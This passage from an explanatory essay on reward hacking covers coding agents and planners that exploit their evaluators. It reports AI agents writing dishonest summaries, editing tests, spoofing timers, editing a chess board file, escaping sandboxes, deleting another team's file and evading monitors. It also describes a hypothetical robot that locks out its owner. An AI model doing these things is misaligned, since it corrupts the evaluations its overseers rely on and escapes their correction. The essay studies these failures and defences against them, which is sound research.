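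| Sales in the following week | The code that the website runs | Customers' decisions |

### A report for a judge model

If a judge model scores the agent's report, T is close to the identity and the agent has as much freedom as a chatbot. It can write "The new routine passes every test and runs four times as fast" in about a dozen tokens whether or not the routine works. The judge can assess only whether the report is plausible, and some judges accept even an answer with no content, such as "Thought Process:".

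The shop could also give the judge a log of every command and its output. The agent can still shape that output through the programs it writes, since a program can print "all tests passed" without testing anything. The agent also chooses what to run, so it could time the routine on one convenient list and never try a harder one. The log is useful only if the judge can tell which program printed each line and notices which tests the agent didn't run.

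False reports are less common than they were. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineer's guide to Anthropic's system card for those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a dishonest-summary rate of 65.2% on coding work, and Claude Fable 5 a rate of 4.6%. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

The false reports that remain can be convincing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer an obvious opportunity to cheat. The graders marked some runs as cheating, but Fable's account of them looked so honest that peralice first suspected a bug in the graders. In fact, the numbers Fable reported using were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

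An agent can tamper with the record too. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An internal OpenAI model was instructed to use particular software for a task, but it ignored the instruction and added code that erased the evidence of how it had reached its result.

### The result of running a program

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Let f be the agent's sorting routine and x₁ … x_k the test lists. The evaluator then receives:

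T(f) = (f(x₁), …, f(x_k))

The score is the share of these outputs that match the correctly sorted lists.

An agent can write "passed" next to a broken routine in a report, but it can't do the same in a unit test, where other software computes the verdict. If the routine returns a list in the wrong order, the test fails, however capable the agent is and however persuasive its code comments are. Execution is therefore a realizability limit, meaning that it restricts which results the agent can produce, as the motors and camera between a robot and its evaluator restrict what the robot can show.

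Passing a sorting test proves only that the program sorted the tested lists. An agent that can see 20 test lists can write a program that stores the 20 sorted versions and looks up the right one. This program really does pass every test. Looking up a long list can also be quicker than sorting it, so the program might get the best score for speed even though it can't sort any other list.

Fresh test lists defeat the lookup table. If a routine gives the wrong output on a share ε of lists, it passes k randomly drawn tests with probability:

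P(pass) = (1 − ε)^k

A routine that fails on 1% of lists has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 0.7% chance of passing 500. Random tests are much worse at catching errors on rare inputs. If the routine mishandles only lists in which every price is the same, random lists will almost never reveal the error.

A test can also check too little. If it checks only that the output is in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and it runs extremely fast. This is an error in the evaluator, like a reward model's high score for gibberish, but it is much easier to fix. A programmer can read the test, find the gap and add a check that every product is still there. Nobody can read a reward model's billions of parameters in the same way.

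An agent can also exploit a speed test by doing some of the work while the timer isn't running. In another of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a routine in NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks. The task came from a public benchmark, and its grader had known flaws. Peralice raised the target speed so that it would not be easy to reach. Fable did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader timed, and tailored its optimizations to the grader's test cases.

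### Changing the test

Execution limits the agent only if the agent can't change the test itself. Software engineers usually keep tests alongside the program, and agents often have permission to edit everything there. Let e stand for whatever the scoring depends on, such as the test files, the settings and the clock:

score = r_e(T_e(y))

In RLHF, the reward model only reads the policy's text, so the text doesn't change e. An agent's commands can change e, so they can affect both what the evaluator receives and how it works.

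An agent that stores the answers to visible tests gives the evaluator misleading input, while one that edits the expected answers so that a broken routine's output counts as correct alters the evaluator itself. Better tests catch stored answers, but even a perfect test doesn't help if the agent can edit it. To prevent such edits, developers have to remove the agent's write access to the tests or score the program with a clean copy.

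METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models, including OpenAI's o3, were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites one exploit from that report that would also work on the sorting task. The model tricked the scoring software by replacing the function that reads the time. An agent that does this can raise its speed score as high as it likes without making the program any faster.

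Palisade Research, another AI safety group, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. One of o3's methods was to edit the file that stored the board, which let it set up any position, not only those it could reach through legal moves and Stockfish's replies. This gave o3 the same freedom over the board that a text policy has over a reward model's input.

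Some exploits are harder to classify because the program's output is an input to the evaluator that also alters it. For example, a program can return an object with its own comparison rule, under which it equals everything. The test file stays the same, but the agent has supplied the comparison that determines whether the test passes.

An agent can also look for the answers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. If an agent copies a correct answer, an unaltered checker rightly marks it as correct, but the score is no longer evidence of skill.

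### How often do agents get round a test?

Zhong and colleagues measured this with tasks whose tests a program can pass only by violating the instructions. They started with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software projects, and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. They made two versions of each task. For the first, they changed the expected result of a single test so that it contradicted the written instructions. For the second, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result.

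The contradictory tests might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the input 2. No function whose output depends only on its input can do that, so any pass is an exploit, and nobody has to judge the agent's intent. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some of the difference may come from runs in which it trusted a single odd test over the instructions, a milder fault than deliberate cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory software tasks, and o3 passed 49%. There was much less cheating on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed result.

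The agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test, changed how comparisons worked, or kept a hidden count so that the same call returned a different result the second time. On the contradictory software tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Agents also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the software even to take a shortcut.

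All of these models are more than a year old. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for later models on similar tests. *Reward Hacking* lists these rates of cheating, with and without a prompt that discourages it:

| Test | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
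| Impossible coding problems | Warning against hacks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Warning against hacks | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. Oddly, the warning made Opus 4.6 cheat more in the graphical interface.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December the safety company Gray Swan published much lower rates for some models, from a test that covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra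 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. On the benchmark that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a model's low rate may partly come from recognizing the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

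### Hiding, isolating and varying the tests

One reply is that these exploits come from careless test design. Developers can hide the tests, run them where the agent can't change anything, and use new inputs each time. Results from Zhong and colleagues support much of this reply. When they hid the tests, successful cheating on the software tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs that seemed to allow for unexpected requirements.

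When the tests were hidden, the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from recognizing particular tests or changing how comparisons worked.

Clearer instructions also helped, as did an option to stop and ask for a human. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

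| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | Software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Both changes make the agent less likely to choose an exploit, but they don't make any exploit impossible. Further training could undo their effect, because a run that ignores the instructions and passes the test gets a higher reward than one that stops. Hidden tests don't depend on the agent's choice in this way.

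*ImpossibleBench* didn't measure the effect of varying the inputs. The formula for random tests suggests that new inputs would stop lookup tables but miss errors on rare lists. Those errors matter more in training than in a single evaluation, because hidden tests still determine the reward. Suppose the shop's hidden lists never contain two products with the same price, and a routine can save time by ignoring that case. Training will favor routines that mishandle equal prices, even though no agent saw the tests.

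A hidden test is safe only while the agent can't reach the file that contains it, and isolation can also fail. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it was supposed to work, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Developers can also have a second model monitor the agent's transcript. Zhong and colleagues tried this with two Claude models, which caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the puzzles. On the software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case the monitor missed, the agent was supposed to stop a program from using outdated setting names. It kept giving those names priority, as the faulty test required, and described this as backward compatibility. A monitor that trusts such explanations is judging text again,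 which gives the agent back the freedom it lost when its code was run.

The monitor can do better if it reads the agent's private reasoning. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice. But according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

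If a monitor's verdict affects the reward, training favors exploits that the monitor misses. In 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. OpenAI has also named its training environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). It now has monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

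### What does a model learn from cheating on tests?

Gleave worried that an undeserved reward might teach a policy something worse than the exploit. Coding agents offer more direct evidence about this than chatbots do, because researchers can usually tell when a program has cheated.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training. The documents matter because a model trained on descriptions of an exploit is more likely to try it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarizes the result: models that discovered the exploits then also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

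Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production environments. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned context-dependent exploits and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. It mostly kept seeking success or reward where it could get them fairly easily. This experiment used only reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's preparatory documents may explain part of the difference. In August 2026, according to InternetUA, Anthropic again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

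The disagreement is about how far the habit spreads. All four studies are consistent with the narrower claim that an agent trained on exploitable tests can carry its cheating over to tests it hasn't seen. Repairing one test after training therefore may not remove the habit.

### Measurements outside the computer

If the shop scores the agent by the next week's sales, the agent can write any sorting routine, but customers decide whether to buy. Similarly, in a laboratory assay, the agent chooses which compound to test, but chemistry determines how the compound reacts. For a robot, physics determines where the arm ends up.

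The measurement still has to reach the evaluator, usually as a number in a file. An agent with write access to the shop's sales database could add sales that never happened, as o3 edited the chessboard. The physical limit applies only to the part of T outside the computer, and the agent may be able to change the rest.

Even an accurate measurement can reward the wrong action. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion did free space, so a score based on free space would have been accurate and high.

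Real measurements are also slow and noisy. Suppose 3% of the shop's visitors buy something, and the faster routine raises this to 3.1%. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a website gives the number of visitors that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.001² ≈ 470,000

The shop could do this once, but a training run may need scores for millions of different programs, so developers often replace the measurement with a learned model that predicts it. When a planner scores imagined outcomes this way, its outputs go directly to the evaluator with no physical step in between, even if the plans are for a robot.

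## Does the lesson carry over to planners that act in the physical world?

A planner is a program that considers several courses of action, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the one it rates highest. To rate outcomes in everyday life, it could use a value model, a learned model of what people want. A value model is much like a reward model, except that it scores states of the world instead of responses to a prompt.

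Results with text policies give reason to worry about planners that act in the physical world. Reward models greatly overrate some strings, and reinforcement learning can find them. A value model is also a neural network trained on a limited number of human judgments, so it probably overrates some states of the world. A powerful planner would find actions that lead to those states, because it picks whatever the value model rates highest. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, exploitation also becomes more likely once the main system has situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and how people evaluate it).

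### The missing step

An exploit for a planner has to be physically possible, and the planner's actions have to be able to bring it about. A text policy's exploit only has to be a string, so the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is not evidence about whether an exploit could meet either of those conditions.

Suppose a value model overrates one in every 10³⁰ of the 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures that the camera could record, and the overrated pictures are scattered at random. There are then about 10⁷¹⁹⁹⁷⁰ of them, but the robot arm can produce only 10²¹ pictures, so the chance that it can produce even one overrated picture is about one in a billion.

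Real errors aren't scattered at random, though, and some are easy to reach. The Go program KataGo lost to an adversary that made only legal moves. Gleave describes a similar result for simulated bodies in an interview with the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020). He trained agents to defeat one particular opponent in games such as sumo wrestling. An agent could influence its opponent only by moving its own body, yet it often won easily with behavior that looked silly but exploited a flaw in the opponent. The simulated physics ruled out nearly all possible inputs to the opponent's network and still left enough that made it fail. But these agents could practice against a fixed opponent in simulation, which a planner in the real world often can't do.

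The reachable set also depends on the tools available to the planner. A robot arm alone can't produce a chosen pattern of pixels in a camera's image, but a robot that can place a screen in front of the camera can produce almost any image. A more capable planner can bring about more states of the world, so its evaluator gets less protection from physical limits.

### Scoring a plan before anyone carries it out

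The best reply to the missing step is that a planner usually scores a plan before acting on it. Let a be a plan, M the world model that predicts the plan's outcome, and V the value model. The planner looks for the plan with the highest value of:

score(a) = V(M(a))

Here M takes the place of the motors, physics and camera. Physics determines what happens after the planner chooses, but doesn't affect the choice. If the planner predicts a room in which every object has floated onto its shelf, the value model scores that room, even though no robot could produce it.

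A perfect world model would predict only outcomes that can happen, so the realizability limit would apply to imagined outcomes too. A learned world model makes mistakes, so the search can exploit its errors as well as the value model's. It may find a plan whose real outcome the value model overrates, or one whose outcome the world model predicts wrongly. For example, the planner might stack all the books on a weak shelf because the world model wrongly predicts that the shelf will hold.

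Some planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences of actions, predicts their results and spends more time on the sequences that score well. Because the search favors sequences only by their scores, it favors overrated outcomes as readily as good ones.

If a judge model rates plans that the planner writes in words, the planner has as much freedom as a coding agent scored on its own report.

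Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker analyzed such designs in 2022, splitting the system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) stresses that the grader doesn't have to exist in the world. The actor's goal could be to find the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't bribe or threaten him, but it can still look for a plan that would mislead him.

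### The optimizer's curse

Comparing more plans makes this problem worse, even if the evaluator is right on average. Suppose every plan is worth zero, and the planner's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. With three plans, that estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The average grows with the number of plans, n, but is never more than √(2 ln n).

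Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is weaker when some plans really are much better than others, because errors then have less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revised the figures from their original simulation but confirmed this pattern.

The curse alone doesn't make comparing plans harmful. If true values vary as much as the errors do, half of a high estimate is real on average, as with a noisy reward model. The plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 then has a true value of about 2.3 on average instead of the estimated 4.6, which is still much better than a plan picked at random.

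Rare, enormous errors are more dangerous. Return to the case where every plan is worth zero, and suppose that the evaluator overrates one plan in a million by 100 points:

| Plans compared | Average error of the chosen plan, ordinary errors only | Chance that the search includes an exploit | Average error of the chosen plan, exploits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0003% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% | 2.52 |
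| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1% | 4.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 63% | 65 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | more than 99.99% | 100 |

A developer who tested this planner on searches of 100 plans would see almost no sign of trouble, even though a search of ten million plans would almost always choose an exploit.

A planner can correct for the optimizer's curse by discounting its estimates. When true values and errors vary equally, the correction is to halve every estimate. This removes the disappointment caused by ordinary errors, but a plan that exploits the evaluator to get an estimate of 100 still ranks first after that estimate is halved to 50. A planner that knew how its evaluator fails could ignore the estimate, because a true value near 100 is practically impossible, while an error that large occurs once in a million plans. But its knowledge of those failures would also be incomplete, and a wide search would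 tend to find plans that the evaluator overrates in ways the planner doesn't know about.

### What happens when the planner acts

A bad plan may score well only on paper, or it may keep its high score after the planner has carried it out. Suppose a household robot has to tidy a bedroom, and a value model scores the camera's view of the room from 0 to 10. With invented scores, three bad plans might turn out like this:

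| Plan | Predicted score | Observed score | What the owner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack all the books on a weak shelf | 9 | 2 | A collapsed shelf and books on the floor |
| Push everything under the bed | 9 | 9 | The same mess, out of sight |
| Hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera | 9 | 9 | The same mess, untouched |

Physics didn't prevent the planner from choosing the plan with the weak shelf, but it kept the plan from earning the predicted score. By comparing that prediction with the observed score, the planner can find the error and correct its world model so that it no longer predicts the shelf will hold. If the planner learns from observed scores, exploits that work only in its world model tend to disappear.

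The comparison doesn't expose the other two plans, because the camera's view matches what the planner predicted. To catch them, someone has to look under the bed or use a second camera. The realizability limit applies to these plans in full, because they must be physically possible. The robot has to actually push the mess under the bed, or find a suitable photograph and hang it up.

Checking plans against observations also means accepting some damage each time a plan fails. A broken shelf is minor damage, and the robot could reduce the risk by adding ten books at a time and checking whether the shelf bends. A planner that takes many small steps like this can rely partly on observations to correct its plans. But if a planner takes one large step that people can't undo, such as demolishing a building, checking afterwards is too late, so its evaluator has to be right in advance.

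### Does every planner try to fool its evaluator?

Turner thinks the problem comes from a particular design, not from planning in general. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about how hard she would judge him to be working. At first, either boy would do his homework. As the boy who cares about her judgment grew cleverer, he would notice flaws in it and start to exploit them. The boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to, because fooling his mother wouldn't help him work harder.

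Turner calls the second kind of agent a grader-optimizer. The term doesn't cover someone who thinks of a few things to do, asks which sounds best and does it, because that person is using the rating to find a good plan and the rating isn't the goal. Similarly, an AI that wanted diamonds would avoid plans likely to deceive it about diamonds, because they would leave it with fewer. It could still choose such a plan by mistake, but it wouldn't search for one. Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He therefore recommends giving up on designs that need such a grader.

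Turner also excludes ordinary reward training from his criticism. A reward during training changes a network's parameters, but the trained network needn't have the reward as its goal. This is another gap in the argument from text policies to planners. When a policy learns to pad its answers, the training algorithm has found the exploit, and the policy may only have acquired a habit. The kind of planner Turner warns about would search for exploits itself every time it made a decision.

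Several researchers replied that any useful planner has to do much the same thing. Steven Byrnes, who studies what brains can teach us about AI safety, wrote that people choose plans more or less by optimizing a grader's output, and doubted that anyone could build a generally intelligent machine that didn't. Jeremy Gillen made a similar objection in an early version of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). Both disagreements narrowed when Turner explained that he objected only to agents whose main goal is a high grade. Gillen said he had misunderstood and would remove the passage.

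Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised an objection in the comments on Turner's essay that still applies after this clarification. He asked how the mother would give her son exactly the right values. She might raise a boy who values difficult work, so he takes harder and harder courses and his grades fall. An AI that developers sometimes rewarded for pictures of diamonds might come to value pictures. One that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might fill the universe with quartz. Neither AI would be trying to fool an evaluator, but its developers would be no better off than if it were.

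Shah thinks both designs optimize strongly for a target that people have specified imperfectly. He thinks it is unclear which is safer, but he sees one advantage in the grader. A grader can represent uncertainty about whether people would prefer diamonds or sapphires and rate plans more highly if they help people decide, whereas an AI with its own values needs the right answer during training. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. For example, if two people both care about school, but one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning, both will probably do well.

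They also disagreed about a short program that Turner wrote to illustrate his alternative. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one that would lead to more predicted diamonds, and repeats. Shah saw it as an ordinary optimizer of a grader that predicts diamonds. Turner answered that it also matters where the changes come from, because an agent with a history of making diamonds would mostly think of better ways to make them and seldom of attacking its own judgment.

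The experiments on text and images partly support Turner here, since ordinary training mostly found exploits close to what the starting policy already produced. But many small improvements can still lead far from the starting point, and Turner's program also works by small improvements. Shah's objection also has support, because the thumbs-up signal behind GPT-4o's flattery was a badly chosen target even if it predicted clicks correctly. Turner and Shah argued mainly from thought experiments and pseudocode, so we can't learn from their exchange how often either failure would occur in a trained planner.

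Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, argued that an AI that doesn't search for the best plan will lose out to competitors that do. Turner replied that searching every plan wastes computation, because the AI has to defend its evaluator against the adversarial plans that its own search turns up. Dai pointed out that people consider only a few plans at a time and still join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. He suggested that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said he now thought the ideas were more common than he had previously believed.

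### Searching less hard

Gillen proposes a compromise, in which the planner optimizes only as hard as its value model is reliable. One way to do this is with a quantilizer. It draws plans from a base distribution, such as plans that people might plausibly write, ranks them by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If p₀ is the share of exploits in the base distribution, then:

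P(exploit) ≤ p₀ / q

If one plan in a million is an exploit and q is 1%, the planner chooses an exploit at most once in 10,000 decisions, whereas the planner that compared ten million plans chose one almost every time.

This limit produces worse plans in ordinary cases. With the normally distributed estimates from before, a plan from the top 1% has an average estimate of about 2.7, while the best of ten million averages 5.3. The limit is similar to a KL limit on a text policy, since choosing from the top 1% moves the distribution of plans by at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Both protect the evaluator only if exploits are rare in the base distribution. Gillen would set q from a bound on how well the value model generalizes to new plans, so a developer would need a trustworthy bound.

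### From a fooled evaluator to a catastrophe

A planner can fool its evaluator without doing any damage. The gibberish story that scored 43.75 was useless, but it hurt nobody. If a robot's planner chose a plan made of such text, the motor controller could not carry it out, and the robot would probably stand still. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* likewise treats the harm from maximizing a proxy as arising under particular conditions.

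Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied to Turner and Baker that an agent may still manipulate a grader that only rates the agent's internal plans, but he saw no link between that and dangerous actions. He also didn't think that a more open-ended task made manipulation more likely. Turner disagreed about open-ended tasks, because more can happen in them and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Turner also thought it far easier to manipulate a person's judgment with a scene from real life than with a position in a video game. His arguments give reason to expect more exploits, but no reason to expect that those exploits would be harmful.

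An argument for catastrophe needs several further premises. The planner must aim at the evaluator's output. Turner doubts that training would produce this aim, and he argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that nobody has ever observed an agent completely committed to one such goal. The planner must also be able to carry out the overrated plan, and the plan must have large effects. Most ways of misjudging a plan to tidy a room would only leave the room messy. Finally, people must fail to notice the harm or fail to stop the planner in time.

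The last of these premises depends on how long the planner keeps counting its score. Suppose the household robot has hung its photograph in front of the camera and earns 9 points a day. If the owner takes the photograph down after one day and the robot then earns 2 points a day, it collects 737 points in a year. If it keeps the owner out of the room, it collects 3,285. A planner that adds up observed scores over a year, and can predict what the owner will do, has a reason to lock the door. A planner that picks the plan that scores best in advance, and never checks the score again, gains nothing by locking the door.
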